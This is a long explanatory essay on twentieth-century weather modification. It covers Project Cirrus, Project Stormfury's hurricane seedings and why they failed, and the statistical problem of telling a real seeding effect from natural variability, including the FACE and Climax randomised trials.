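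The timing of King's turn bears more directly on the question. Marquardt reports that later investigations found the turn began before the seeding, but Reade puts it within a few hours after. The disagreement is understandable because nobody was tracking the centre continuously. On the morning of 14 October, aircraft radar seemed to show two centres about 250 miles apart, and for a time some people thought a new storm had formed and struck Georgia. The Air Weather Service rejected that idea in 1948, and so did Hagen and Landsea (2013), in *Best Track Committee Re-Analysis Comments for 1947*, when they re-examined the season for the official hurricane record.

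Reade does not think the seeding caused the hurricane's turn, whatever the exact hour it happened. He relies on a 1957 study that combined data on the surrounding weather with dozens of ship reports and observations from Navy flights unrelated to the experiment. The study found evidence that the hurricane would have headed for Savannah anyway. Given this study and similar evidence from earlier storms, the seeding very probably did not affect the storm's path.

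People sometimes make this point by comparing energies instead. Marquardt quotes Bob Sheets, a former director of the National Hurricane Center, who compared the heat a hurricane releases in a day to 400 hydrogen bombs of 20 megatons each. Turning 82 kilograms of dry ice into gas absorbs around 47 million joules. By Sheets's comparison, a hurricane releases that much in about a ten-millionth of a second. This would not have bothered Langmuir, who thought of dry ice as a trigger and expected the clouds to provide the energy. But he had no observed series of steps leading from a broken cloud at the edge of a hurricane to a new course for the whole storm.

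### The forecast of 1948

Langmuir still wrote in Fortune in 1948 that there was a "reasonable probability" that people would be able to abolish most hurricane damage within one or two years.

The forecast is odd even if he was right about Savannah. In that case, he had taken a hurricane that was heading out to sea and sent it into a city. Nobody had predicted or chosen the turn, and nobody knew how to produce the opposite one, so he would have had a dangerous amount of influence over the hurricane but no control. To prevent damage, he would have needed to know in advance which way a given treatment would push a given storm. He had only one case to learn from, and Cirrus never seeded another hurricane.

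The claims about steering storms also contrast sharply with the project's own technical record. The final report that Langmuir and his colleagues compiled in December 1948 includes ten papers on subjects such as the freezing of water, the break-up of falling drops and the seeding of low cloud sheets, but none of them is about hurricanes.

### Seeding New Mexico by the week

The hurricane alarmed General Electric's lawyers again, and Langmuir turned his attention to New Mexico, where the project did most of its seeding. There he used silver iodide smoke and made even larger claims. He said that a few cents' worth had set off dozens of rainstorms. One of them reportedly covered 4,000 square miles and dropped 200 billion gallons of water, an average of about seven centimetres. Langmuir insisted that natural rain could not account for it.

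The Weather Bureau's scientists looked at the same storm and found that a warm front had moved in from the Gulf of Mexico the day before. This is a good reply, because silver iodide adds no water to the sky. The front brought in more than 700 million tonnes of water, which was enough to explain the heavy rain. Seeding might still have changed when or where some of the rain fell, but the size of the storm was no evidence that it had.

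Langmuir's best response to such objections was to seed on a regular schedule. From December 1949 the project ran a silver iodide generator on the ground in New Mexico on the same days each week, and he searched the rainfall records for a seven-day cycle. He reported finding one both nearby and far to the east, across the Ohio Valley and over much of the country.

In principle this was a clever experiment. As with the gammas, he was trying to make a recognisable mark on the weather, but in time instead of in space. He had fixed the seven-day interval beforehand, so critics could not accuse him of trying every possible interval until one fitted.

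But the atmosphere produces weekly rhythms on its own. The long waves in the westerly winds bring storms across the middle latitudes every few days, and sometimes the spacing settles near a week for a while. Meteorologists replied to Langmuir that such runs occur without seeding. A natural rhythm could look convincing without matching the generator's schedule exactly. Storms arriving every 6.8 days would be only one day out of step with a weekly timetable after five weeks, and would take more than seventeen weeks to fall completely out of step.

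Langmuir answered that such a strong, lasting rhythm, in step with his generator over such a large area, was far too improbable to be a coincidence. His argument depended on treating each week and each rain gauge as separate evidence. But one storm can wet hundreds of gauges, and when storms have settled into a weekly pattern, this week's rain is a good guide to next week's. A thousand readings may amount to only a handful of independent ones, which makes coincidence less improbable. Private pilots had also begun seeding clouds in six states, which made it even harder to trace any effect to one generator. Natural weather would have been much less likely to match an irregular timetable with the days chosen at random.

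Langmuir claimed effects over greater and greater distances, and at one point he argued that his aircraft were changing the weather as far away as Scotland. Some people believed him. In 1952 Senator Blair Moody of Michigan promised a Congressional inquiry into a run of rainy weekends that Langmuir claimed to have caused and that were hurting the state's tourism.

### What Cirrus did establish

By then the project was nearly over. The Korean War had diverted its aircraft and crews, and flying stopped in September 1952. The project had made more than 225 research flights, more than 116 of which seeded clouds. Reade judged that the flights produced no conclusive results on how effective seeding was.

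That verdict is fair to rainmaking but too harsh on the physics. Cirrus repeatedly demonstrated, without computer simulation, that people could turn supercooled cloud to ice where and when they chose. This meets the definition of control, though only for one property of one kind of cloud. In the careful laboratory work behind it, researchers measured how many crystals each method could make, at what temperature and how fast.

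Seeding adds little rain unless the cloud is short of natural ice-forming particles, and Schaefer found that the number of these particles in the free air varied erratically. For rain to reach the ground, the ice crystals must also grow heavy enough to fall and then survive the drier air below the cloud. The snow that Schaefer made on 13 November 1946 did not reach the ground.

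## Why did Project Stormfury seem to weaken hurricanes, and what undid the result?

After seeding the hurricane that hit Savannah in 1947, American scientists did not seed another for fourteen years. According to *The National Hurricane Research Project* (Dorst, 2007), the subject was so sensitive that when a team tested a new seeding device on research flights into Hurricane Daisy in 1958, its leaders kept the test secret.

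The government still had good reason to want weaker hurricanes. The 1954 season killed more than 193 people in the United States and did over $756 million of damage, and Congress gave the Weather Bureau money for hurricane research the next year. Cecil Gentry, who directed Stormfury during its best-known experiment, calculated in *The Hurricane Modification Project* (1970) that if ten more years of research cut the damage from a single severe hurricane by only a tenth, the country would earn a return of 1,000 percent.

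Robert Simpson, who led the Weather Bureau's hurricane research, thought he knew where a small intervention might weaken a storm. Aircraft icing in 1947 had suggested to him that the inner part of a hurricane held a lot of supercooled water. In 1960 his colleague Herbert Riehl flew over Hurricane Donna in a Navy jet and saw the storm's outflow streaming from one mass of merged thunderclouds at the eyewall. In 1961 Simpson proposed seeding those clouds. The Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, California, was already developing canisters that released silver iodide smoke as they burned, so aircraft could seed a large cloud within minutes.

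### Two theories of how freezing could slow the wind

Simpson's first hypothesis, which he published in 1964 with the cloud scientist Joanne Malkus, was about air pressure. The pressure in a hurricane is lowest at the centre and rises outwards, most steeply near the eyewall. This slope in pressure pushes the air inwards and keeps it moving in a circle. If we ignore friction and the Earth's rotation, the two are related by

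v²/r = (1/ρ) × Δp/Δr

where v is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, ρ the density of the air and Δp/Δr the steepness of the slope.

Simpson wanted to flatten the slope by using silver iodide to freeze the supercooled water in the eyewall. The freezing would warm the air, and because warm air is lighter than cold air, the pressure underneath would fall. As long as the pressure at the centre did not fall as well, the slope would become gentler and the wind would slow. Because v depends on the square root of the slope, slowing the wind by 10 percent would take a 19 percent cut in the slope.

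Stanley Rosenthal, who built computer models at the government's hurricane laboratory in Miami, saw a problem with this. Air flows into a hurricane near the sea, rises in the eyewall and leaves at the top, and the heat released in the eyewall drives this circulation. Extra heat there would probably speed up the circulation, which would then pull in more water vapour and spinning air and might strengthen the storm. Sheets (1973), in *Analysis of STORMFURY Data Using the Variational Optimization Approach*, considered this the most significant of Rosenthal's arguments.

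After Rosenthal's numerical experiments, he and others put forward the second hypothesis, that seeding could make a new eyewall grow farther out. Aircraft would seed from the eyewall outwards, or entirely outside it, so that the clouds there drew off some of the air flowing in at low levels. The old eyewall would then lose moisture and momentum. The project's scientists had been moving towards this idea for some years. Dorst writes that by 1963 they already expected seeding to make the eyewall re-form farther out.

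Testing the two hypotheses required almost the same flights, but the places where crews dropped their canisters differed by a few kilometres. Both hypotheses depended on there being plenty of supercooled water high in the storm.

### What Rosenthal's model could test

The project's annual report for 1969, U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), includes Rosenthal's account of his computer model of a hurricane. The model was much more detailed than the single-layer model of the atmosphere that Charney's team had run on ENIAC. It had seven levels, from the sea surface to the top of the storm, and divided the storm into rings 10 km apart, out to 440 km from the centre. The simulated storm drew heat and moisture from a warm sea, and Rosenthal considered its growth and structure fairly realistic.

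He also listed two major deficiencies in the model. Thunderclouds were too small for its rings to resolve, so he had to use a simple rule for the heat they released. And the simulated storm was perfectly round, with no surrounding weather, so he could compare it only with some sort of average hurricane. Gentry added that such models could not predict how seeding would affect a storm's path, which was what people in Savannah had worried about. To address that worry, Stormfury's rules in 1969 let crews seed a hurricane only if the chance of its centre coming within 50 miles of a populated area in the next 24 hours was no more than 10 percent.

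For the seeding tests, Rosenthal let the storm settle until its strongest surface wind changed by less than 1 metre per second over a day. He then reran that day, adding heat at two upper levels for ten hours. This let him compare a "seeded" storm with the same storm unseeded, which is impossible with a real hurricane.

In one of these runs he added the heat between 25 and 45 km from the centre. After eight hours a new wind maximum had formed at 40 km, and the wind at the old maximum had dropped by about 3 metres per second. Six hours after the heating stopped, the strongest surface wind was about 5 metres per second slower than in the unseeded storm. But much of the storm farther out was windier than before, and about 3 km up, the peak wind was stronger than in the unseeded storm for most of the run. So even in the model, seeding weakened the worst winds partly by spreading strong winds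 over a larger area, which would have left places 40 km from the centre worse off for a while.

Another run gave the figure the project quoted most, a fall of about 15 percent in the strongest wind at sea level. Rosenthal made these runs in November 1969, after seeing the results of that summer's field experiment, so the 15 percent figure was not a forecast. Simpler runs in 1968 had helped the planners decide where to seed.

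Rosenthal added the heat that Gentry believed seeding would release, 2 °C every half hour for ten hours, without simulating how silver iodide acts on water droplets. Freezing one gram of water warms a kilogram of air by a third of a degree, so this meant freezing about six grams of water in every kilogram of air each half hour. Rosenthal called his treatment of seeding extremely crude and said that the results should serve as guidance at best. His model could help show how a hurricane would respond to heating in a particular place, but not whether silver iodide would produce that heating.

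### The first two hurricanes

The Weather Bureau and the Navy tried Simpson's idea on Hurricane Esther in September 1961, the year before they formally set up Stormfury. On the first day an aircraft dropped eight large canisters from 43,600 feet. Within an hour one radar had lost its echo from a wide section of the storm downwind of the seeding, and the strongest winds fell by 9 percent at 7,000 feet and 14 percent at 20,000 feet. Most of the next day's canisters fell into the clear air of the eye.

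Two years later the project seeded Hurricane Beulah. On the first day the silver iodide missed its target clouds. On the second it reached the eyewall, and Dorst says the changes that followed matched what the scientists expected. This encouraged them, but they realised they knew too little about how hurricanes change naturally to conclude that seeding had caused the changes.

From 1965 to 1968, no suitable hurricane entered the area where the project was allowed to seed storms. Some, like Betsy in 1965 and Faith in 1966, passed just outside it. The aircraft flew into unseeded storms instead, partly to find out how hurricanes behave on their own.

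### Hurricane Debbie

On August 18, 1969, Hurricane Debbie was about 650 nautical miles from the project's base in Puerto Rico. This was near the limit of the aircraft's range, but the planners went ahead with seeding rather than wait and risk the storm turning away.

Five Navy jets seeded the storm about two hours apart. Each crossed the eye at 33,000 feet, entered the eyewall on the north-north-east side and dropped 208 canisters in two or three minutes, along a line running outwards from the belt of strongest winds. Together they dropped 1,040 canisters that day, each containing at least 120 grams of silver iodide. Two other aircraft took turns flying back and forth through the storm at 12,000 feet to measure the wind, from three hours before the first seeding until five or six hours after the last. The crews repeated the operation on 20 August.

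| Date | Strongest wind before the first seeding | Strongest wind 5 to 6 hours after the fifth | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 98 knots (181 km/h) | 68 knots (126 km/h) | 31% |
| 20 August | 99 knots (183 km/h) | 84 knots (156 km/h) | 15% |

The energy of moving air depends on the square of its speed, so Gentry calculated that the energy of the strongest winds had fallen by 52 percent on the first day and 28 percent on the second. The storm recovered in between, starting to strengthen again about eight hours after the last seeding on the 18th.

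Gentry thought the data were "very suggestive" that seeding had changed the storm, for several reasons. The winds fell when they should have if seeding worked. The central pressure rose on 18 August at a rate he had found in only 9 percent of 502 periods of similar length in other tropical cyclones. The drop in wind on the 20th was smaller, but changes that fast still occurred on considerably fewer than half of hurricane days. And Rosenthal's model produced a decline of roughly the right size and timing.

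He also wrote that nobody knew whether seeding had caused the decrease or whether it was natural. He had good reason for doubt, since pressure had risen as fast without seeding in 9 percent of the 502 periods, or about 45 of them. That figure was for pressure because he had fewer measurements of wind. Debbie's strongest wind was down by 31 percent after about thirteen hours, but Sheets noted that the wind at a fixed position in a hurricane could easily change by 30 percent or more within a few minutes.

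The match with the model was also weaker than it looked. Rosenthal's 15 percent decline was in the wind at sea level, while the aircraft had measured Debbie's winds at 12,000 feet. Gentry acknowledged in the annual report that the decline was smaller at the model level nearest that height.

Gentry found other possible effects of seeding in radar pictures of the eye, but they differed from day to day. On the 18th the eye suddenly widened about an hour and a quarter after several of the seedings. On the 20th the rotation of the oval eye seemed to respond, slowing within ten minutes of each seeding and speeding up an hour and a half later. The eye took about two hours to turn once, and the crews were seeding about every two hours, so a natural rhythm could have matched the timing of the seedings all day, as with Langmuir's weekly rain.

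A panel of five outside scientists, including Edward Lorenz of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the Debbie experiment that winter. They found the results encouraging and wanted the project to repeat the experiment. They also said the existing analysis did not prove that seeding had weakened the storm, and that further analysis probably could not. Similar declines and recoveries were easy to find in the records of unseeded hurricanes.

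The panel's first recommendation concerned the water and ice in the clouds. Nobody had measured how much supercooled water there was at the heights the jets had seeded, or how much of it had turned to ice. One aircraft was supposed to climb to 22,000 feet on 18 August to study the clouds, but it lost an engine supercharger and had to stay at 12,000 feet, where the air was too warm for supercooled water. The project had used thirteen aircraft, carried out five seedings and recorded a large drop in wind speed, but it had no evidence that the seeding had turned supercooled water to ice, which was the first step in its theory.

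### From Debbie to Ginger

The government's weather agency promoted the Debbie results at a press conference, according to NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding*, although the scientists cautioned that they needed many more experiments. A federal committee made Stormfury a national pilot project in 1970, and the project then received extra money.

The theory changed as well. The next annual report, U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY* (1971), says that in 1969 and early 1970 researchers still hypothesized that freezing would warm the air outside the core and so alter the temperature and pressure gradients. It then offers "a new and better explanation" for what had happened to Debbie. Rosenthal set out the second hypothesis, with its competing clouds, in 1971. A theory that researchers develop after seeing a result may well be right, but they need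 a new storm to test it.

The new storm, Ginger, in September 1971, was a poor candidate for seeding. It was old and sprawling, with winds of no more than 65 knots some 30 to 40 nautical miles from its centre. The scientists decided that seeding near the eyewall was pointless and instead seeded the outer rainbands on two days, using about 600 flares on the second. The radar echoes brightened briefly, but the clouds did not grow noticeably.

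Ginger was the last hurricane Stormfury seeded. The Navy and the Air Force left the project after the 1972 season, and the Atlantic produced few suitable storms for the rest of the decade. Attempts to move the work to the Pacific, where storms were more common, failed because of political objections and fears of legal liability.

In all, the project seeded four hurricanes on eight days. NOAA counts four days on which the winds fell by 10 to 30 percent. The scientists attributed the lack of response on the other four to bad aim or unsuitable storms. Some of those explanations were fair, since silver iodide that misses a cloud can't freeze it. But researchers who count every decline as a success and explain away every other day will see signs of success even when the treatment does nothing. Eight days in four storms were far too few to tell whether seeding worked.

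### Was there anything to freeze?

In 1978 Helmut Weickmann, a cloud physicist at NOAA, went through the seedings one by one. He argued in his paper *Project STORMFURY* that a mature hurricane has little supercooled water for silver iodide to freeze.

He began with how rain forms over the ocean, where the air has fewer of the particles on which droplets form, so clouds tend to have fewer and larger drops. These collide and merge into rain while the air is still above 0 °C. A strong updraft could still carry the water higher, but the aircraft that flew through Debbie had found a lot of rain in the eyewall and updrafts of no more than 6 or 7 metres per second. So most of the water would fall out before it became supercooled. Radar observations of Hurricane Donna fitted this account. The freezing level was at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, and 78 percent of the storm's radar echoes had tops below 20,000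 feet.

He also thought that most of the water that did get higher froze naturally. Radar pictures of hurricanes often include a "bright band", a layer of strong echoes just below the freezing level, where falling snow starts to melt. The echoes are strong because wet flakes stick together and reflect radar well. Widespread bright bands meant that snow was already falling through large parts of these storms.

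Some evidence suggested that hurricanes did contain supercooled water. An aircraft in Esther had run into heavy icing at 20,000 feet, and Sheets wrote in 1973 that recent flights had confirmed significant amounts of supercooled water in eyewall clouds. A specialist whom Weickmann himself quoted was struck by how many towering, active clouds he saw close to the bright bands. Hurricanes probably did contain pockets of supercooled water, enough to ice up an aircraft but far less than the theory required.

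### The 31-second calculation

Even if the supercooled water had been there, seeding would have added little to the heat the hurricane was already getting from condensation. Weickmann reported a 1976 calculation, by himself and two colleagues, that compared the two. They assumed a cloud base at 22 °C, an updraft of 5 metres per second and one gram of supercooled water per kilogram of air. On the assumptions most favourable to the second hypothesis, seeding would add no more than 2 percent to the heat of condensation. The clouds would supply the same amount on their own in 31 seconds.

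A rough version of the sum shows why the figure is so small:

1. Air at 22 °C near the sea can hold about 17 grams of water vapour per kilogram. Condensing a gram of vapour releases about 2,500 joules, so if nearly all of it condenses on the way up, each kilogram of air gains about 42,000 joules.
2. Freezing one gram of water releases 335 joules, or 0.8 percent of that. Vapour then settles on the new ice and releases more heat, which could bring the total to around 850 joules, or 2 percent.
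3. In 31 seconds, air rising at 5 metres per second climbs 155 metres. Just above the cloud base, about a third of a gram of vapour condenses in each kilogram over that distance, and this also releases around 850 joules.

Simpson, like Langmuir, would have answered that seeding was only a trigger. If dynamic seeding worked as intended, 2 percent might be enough to start a cloud growing.

Weickmann replied that hurricane clouds vary naturally by more than 2 percent. Changes of this size happen constantly in a storm, so there is no obvious reason why one more, caused by an aircraft, should reorganise it. He also doubted that anyone knew which way seeding would push the storm. His team had once dropped 1,500 grams of silver iodide into a vigorous Colorado cloud at below −20 °C and expected it to grow. Instead, it started to rain out ten minutes later and soon dissolved. The crews over Debbie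 had released their canisters in similarly cold air. The Colorado cloud was a single case in very different weather, but it was enough to leave the direction of the effect in doubt.

Rosenthal's simulations also assumed more freezing than these figures allow, about six grams of water per kilogram of air every half hour. With one gram per kilogram and a 5-metre-per-second updraft, rising air would bring fresh water into the seeded layer only two or three times in that half hour. The heating would be about 0.8 °C instead of 2 °C, and only inside the updrafts, which cover a small part of the storm. Even if the rest of his model was right, his 15 percent would have depended on more heat than the crews could plausibly deliver.

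Weickmann judged the four storms differently from the project. He thought seeding probably had changed some of Esther's clouds, because the radar echo disappeared downwind of the canisters, as it should if droplets turn to ice. He found Beulah's better day inconclusive. The crew had blamed their failure with Ginger on using too much silver iodide. Weickmann pointed out that more silver iodide should have frozen more water and released more heat, and he thought instead that the seeding had had no effect.

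Weickmann's objection to the Debbie result is less convincing. He called it "physically inconceivable" that the winds should respond five hours after the last seeding. But Gentry had reported a gradual decline that began soon after the second seeding and ended five hours after the last. A slow change in the storm's structure could take that long. Weickmann was right that the delay was too long for a direct effect of silver iodide, which would have rained out or blown away by then.

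### Hurricanes that replace their own eyewalls

Observations from new aircraft settled much of the argument. In 1976 and 1977 NOAA acquired two P-3 Orions, four-engined planes with much better instruments. With no hurricanes available for seeding, its scientists flew the planes into unseeded ones, including Anita in 1977, David and Frederic in 1979 and Allen in 1980. Back-to-back missions let them watch a storm continuously for days.

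NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* reports that measurements inside the clouds showed a great deal of ice and very little supercooled water. This weakened the theory, because silver iodide had little water left to freeze and the natural ice could freeze that water without it.

The flights also showed that intense hurricanes often replace their eyewalls without seeding, which temporarily weakens the strongest winds and moves them farther from the centre. Hugh Willoughby and his colleagues described this cycle in 1982. Under the second hypothesis, seeding would cause the same sequence of events.

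Until then, the case that seeding had weakened Debbie had rested on how unusual the changes were. Now eyewall replacement, a common natural process, could explain them, and Debbie had shown signs of it. When the aircraft returned on 20 August 1969, they found two eyewalls, at about 10 and 20 nautical miles from the centre. The second had formed on the 19th, when nobody was seeding. By the last seeding on the 20th, the inner one had nearly disappeared. Gentry had thought the double eyewall made the result more impressive, because the inner winds began to fall after the second seeding while the outer winds didn't fall until after the fifth. But in a hurricane that is replacing its eyewall, the inner winds would weaken first even without seeding.

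The cycle also undermines Gentry's 9 percent figure, which came from comparing Debbie with a general collection of periods from other tropical cyclones. Eyewall replacement happens most often in the most intense hurricanes, and Stormfury looked for strong storms with clear eyewalls, so it was choosing hurricanes that were more likely than most to weaken soon. In such storms, the chance of a sudden weakening may be much higher than 9 percent.

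Seeding may still have affected Debbie, perhaps by helping along an eyewall replacement that had already started. But the storm's weakening can be explained without seeding, and the supercooled water that silver iodide was supposed to freeze was scarce. It is therefore very unlikely that seeding caused most of the decline.

### The 1985 verdict

Stormfury officially ended in 1983. Two years later Willoughby, David Jorgensen, Robert Black and Rosenthal published a review of the project in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. They concluded that seeding had little prospect of success, because hurricanes contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water. Seeding had appeared to work in the 1960s, they wrote, because the scientists could not tell its effects from a hurricane's natural behaviour. Rosenthal's own model calculations had shaped the Debbie experiment,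 so his part in the review reflects well on the laboratory.

The review assessed only one method, so it did not rule out weakening hurricanes by other means. Stormfury's own advisers had suggested looking into alternatives, such as reducing the heat and moisture a storm takes from the sea, but Gentry knew of no practical way to do that under hurricane winds. By the mid-1980s, government funding for weather modification was also disappearing.

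Stormfury's flights did much more for the study of hurricanes than for their control. The project needed flights into unseeded storms for comparison, and in 1966 these gave scientists a detailed picture of a major hurricane, Inez. The seeding was also part of the reason scientists got the new P-3 aircraft, which they used to collect the evidence against it. In August 1969, while Stormfury's planes were committed to Debbie, Hurricane Camille was intensifying in the Gulf of Mexico, and two Navy aircraft could not get into it at a critical time. Simpson, by then head of the National Hurricane Center, had to persuade the Air Force to send a plane from California. Afterwards he told Vice President Spiro Agnew about the poor state of the fleet, and the row that followed eventually led to the P-3s.

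In 1982 the laboratory began using its aircraft to measure the winds that steer hurricanes, starting with another hurricane named Debbie. Crews flew around the storm and dropped instruments on parachutes, so that forecasters could put the readings into their computer models.

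## How can a real effect be told from what would have happened anyway?

Rosenthal could run his simulated hurricane with and without seeding, but Hurricane Debbie happened only once. The effect of seeding a storm is the difference between what the storm did and what it would have done unseeded. The attribution problem is that nobody can observe what it would have done unseeded.

A real effect is fairly easy to identify when something similar nearby was left untreated. When the Cirrus crews cut shapes into sheets of cloud, they could compare the seeded parts with the cloud around them. A hurricane has no such comparison nearby, and its winds rise and fall a great deal naturally. Stormfury's scientists had to compare Debbie with other hurricanes, which works only if they know how often other hurricanes weaken in the same way. In February 1970 the project's advisers wrote that knowledge of natural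 variability was still "quite inadequate" for this, according to the 1969 annual report from the U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA. They asked for flights into unseeded storms, using the same routine as the flights after seeding.

### How much depends on the base rate

How often something happens without treatment is its base rate. The following calculation is an illustration, not one that Stormfury's scientists made. By NOAA's count, the winds fell by 10 to 30 percent on four of the eight seeded days. Suppose that seeding does nothing, that such a fall happens naturally on a share p of days, and that each day is independent of the others. The chance of exactly k falls in eight days is then

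C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of eight (70 when k is 4). Adding up the results for k = 4 to 8 gives the chance of four or more falls:

| Natural rate of such falls | Chance of four or more in eight days |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 19% |

If a hurricane had a 9 percent chance of weakening without seeding, luck is a poor explanation for Stormfury's record, but if the chance was 30 percent, getting that record by luck is slightly more likely than rolling a six with one die.

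Each of these rates has some support, but nobody had good enough measurements to choose among them. The 9 percent is Gentry's figure for how often central pressure rises as fast as Debbie's did on 18 August, the most dramatic of the four days. An appendix to the 1969 annual report used 483 twelve-hour periods from Atlantic hurricanes and treated changes in the strongest wind as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 12 percent. On that curve, the wind falls by 10 percent or more about one time in five, but these winds were estimated from pressure readings. A rate of 30 percent is also believable, given how often intense storms replace their eyewalls.

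Assuming that the days were independent also makes the project's results look stronger than they were, because the eight days came from only four storms. The appendix defended the assumption by estimating that fresh air would replace all the air within 60 nautical miles of a storm's centre in about 18 hours. That is a good reason to think the silver iodide from one seeding had gone before the next, but not that the storm had started afresh. Debbie's second eyewall, which formed between the two seeded days, shows that it had not. If both days in a storm always turned out alike, the eight days would count as only four independent observations, and the 0.3 percent in the table would become 4 percent.

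The appendix also calculated how far Debbie ought to change a sceptic's mind. It compared the hypothesis that seeding does nothing with the hypothesis that seeding lowers the wind by 10 percent on average. On the bell curve above, a fall of x percent is more probable under the second hypothesis by a factor of

exp((20x − 100) / 288)

For Debbie's falls, rounded to 30 and 15 percent, the factors are 5.7 and 2.0, which multiply to about 11. Someone who had thought the hypotheses equally likely should be 92 percent confident that seeding works, and someone who had given it one chance in ten should be 56 percent confident. According to the appendix, even pessimists had to reconsider.

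This is a sensible way to reason, but the result still depends on how much storms change naturally. If natural changes in storms like Debbie had a standard deviation of 20 percent instead of 12, the combined factor would drop from 11 to 2.4, and the sceptic would end up at 21 percent. As acknowledged in the appendix, the hypotheses were also formed after the results were known, when they could have been chosen to fit.

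### Excuses for the days when nothing happened

Stormfury's scientists had an explanation for each of the four days without a response. Each explanation may be right, but accepting all of them makes the test much less reliable. Suppose again that the winds fall naturally on 30 percent of days. At least four falls in eight days would then happen by luck 19 percent of the time. Striking out the four failures leaves four falls in four days, which would happen by luck only 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴), so the same storms now seem to provide evidence more than twenty times stronger.

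Excluding a day is fair if the same rule applies to every day. If a canister misses its cloud on a day when the wind happens to drop, that day should be excluded too. In practice, people are more likely to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

The scientists blamed "overseeding", or too much silver iodide, for the poor results of both seedings of Ginger, though the first used 31 flares and the second, two days later, used 600. Weickmann complained that this had become the customary excuse for disappointing weather modification experiments. If failures can be blamed on either too little or too much silver iodide, no result can count against the theory.

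Scientists have two good remedies. They can write down before a flight what counts as a proper seeding, and have someone who has not seen the wind data apply the rule. Or they can count every day on which they meant to seed, whatever went wrong, which medical researchers call "intention to treat". If crews miss their clouds on one day in four, this second method will make a true effect of 10 percent look like 7.5 percent, but it prevents anyone from improving the result by dropping days.

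### What a randomised trial adds

Since no storm has an untreated copy, researchers compare groups. They first decide that a day or a cloud is suitable, and only then use a coin toss or a sealed envelope to determine whether to seed it. This answers Reichelderfer's complaint that seeders picked clouds that were already ripe for rain, because the seeded and unseeded clouds are now equally ripe.

With random assignment, a difference between the groups comes either from seeding or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. One method is to shuffle the labels "seeded" and "unseeded" among the days thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. A p-value of 0.05 means that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least this large one time in twenty.

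This works only if people carry out the random draw properly. The statistician Jerzy Neyman reported in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that his group had found evidence of some difficulty with the randomisation in a seeding trial called Whitetop.

Good trials take three further precautions:

- Blinding keeps the people who do the work or judge the results from knowing which days were the seeded ones. Estimating rainfall from radar involves many small choices, and hope can influence them.
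- Researchers name the effect they are looking for in advance. If seeding does nothing and they test twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.
- They measure every step between the treatment and the result. For rain, they need to know whether the silver iodide reached the cloud, whether it found supercooled water, whether that water froze, whether the cloud then grew, and whether more rain reached the ground.

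Hurricanes would have been a hard subject for a trial like this. With the appendix's standard deviation of 12 percent and a true effect of 10 percent, the trial would have needed about 18 seeded and 18 unseeded days to have an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. Crews could seed on eight days between 1961 and 1971. At that rate, the trial would have taken about fifty years. Ordinary rain and snow clouds are far more plentiful, so researchers ran their trials on those.

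### Florida: a promising result that failed on repetition

The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment (FACE) tested dynamic seeding, the idea behind Stormfury's second hypothesis, over a target area of 13,000 square kilometres in south Florida. One of its leaders was Joanne Simpson, who had worked on Stormfury's first hypothesis under the name Joanne Malkus. On suitable summer days, aircraft dropped flares into the tops of growing clouds, and a random draw decided whether the flares held 70 grams of silver iodide or only sand (Silverman, 1984, *Scientific Weather Modification Experimentation in the United States*).

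The early results depended on how the team analysed them. Woodley, Simpson and colleagues (1977), in *Rainfall Results, 1970-1975*, reported on 48 experimental days. They found no evidence that seeding had appreciably altered the rainfall when they did not sort the days into types or adjust for the weather. Their report on the seasons up to 1976, *NOAA's Florida area cumulus experiment* (1977), called the first results "most encouraging". In the final figures for this first phase, average rainfall on seeded days was about 50 percent higher in the most heavily treated clouds (p = 0.01) and about 25 percent higher over the whole target (p = 0.09). Most of the gain came from six or seven seeded days of very heavy rain.

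The researchers then did what Stormfury never could and ran the experiment again, with the tests fixed in advance. FACE-2 covered 61 days in the summers of 1978 to 1980. The team put its rainfall figures in order while the draw was still secret, as the title of *FACE-2 data reductions and analyses (prior to disclosure of the treatment decisions)* (1981) records. It also set three levels of success, each of which had to be met before the next could count:

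1. Rain on seeded days should be heavier and should peak later than on unseeded days.
2. Total rain in the six hours after seeding should be higher on the 51 days when crews used at least 60 flares. They had seeded on 25 of those days and dropped sand on 26.
3. The same should hold for all 61 days.

FACE-2 failed at the first and weakest level. The rain even tended to peak earlier, when the theory required it to peak later.

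Defenders of dynamic seeding responded with evidence from individual rain cells. *Results of seeding for dynamic effects on rain-cell properties in FACE-2* used radar to track each cell from start to finish, measuring its height, area, duration and total rain. The results suggested that seeding had affected the cells. This matters because growth in single cells was supposed to be the first step, but it doesn't show that seeding increased rain over a large area, which is the claim FACE-2 was meant to test. A cell that grows may take moist air from its neighbours and leave the total unchanged. The cell analysis was also not one of the three tests the team had agreed on.

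Silverman criticized both phases for being mainly "black-box" experiments, in which researchers compared the rain on seeded and unseeded days without observing the steps in between. When FACE-2 failed, researchers could not tell from the rainfall totals whether the clouds had failed to freeze, grow or merge. He contrasted this with HIPLEX-1, an experiment on smaller clouds in Montana, where researchers did observe the steps. They learned that snow pellets grew mainly at temperatures below −10 °C, above the height at which the aircraft had seeded, so they knew which part of their theory to change. NOAA links FACE's failure to the collapse of federal funding for weather modification.

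### Colorado: choosing the comparison halfway through

Researchers at Colorado State University reported even larger effects from a randomised experiment on winter clouds at Climax, Colorado, in the 1960s. According to *Cloud Seeding History* (2025), by their long-standing critic Arthur Rangno, the first Climax experiment appeared to show 50 to 100 percent more snow. A second experiment seemed to be confirming this, and the government based a large pilot project for the Colorado River basin mainly on the first result.

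Snowfall varies widely, so the Climax researchers, like most others, compared their target area with control stations, which are gauges outside the seeded area that show how much snow fell naturally each day. They chose those stations halfway through the first experiment. In *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments* (1993), Rangno and Peter Hobbs found that seeding had no effect on precipitation after that point. They also found faults in how the team carried out the randomisation.

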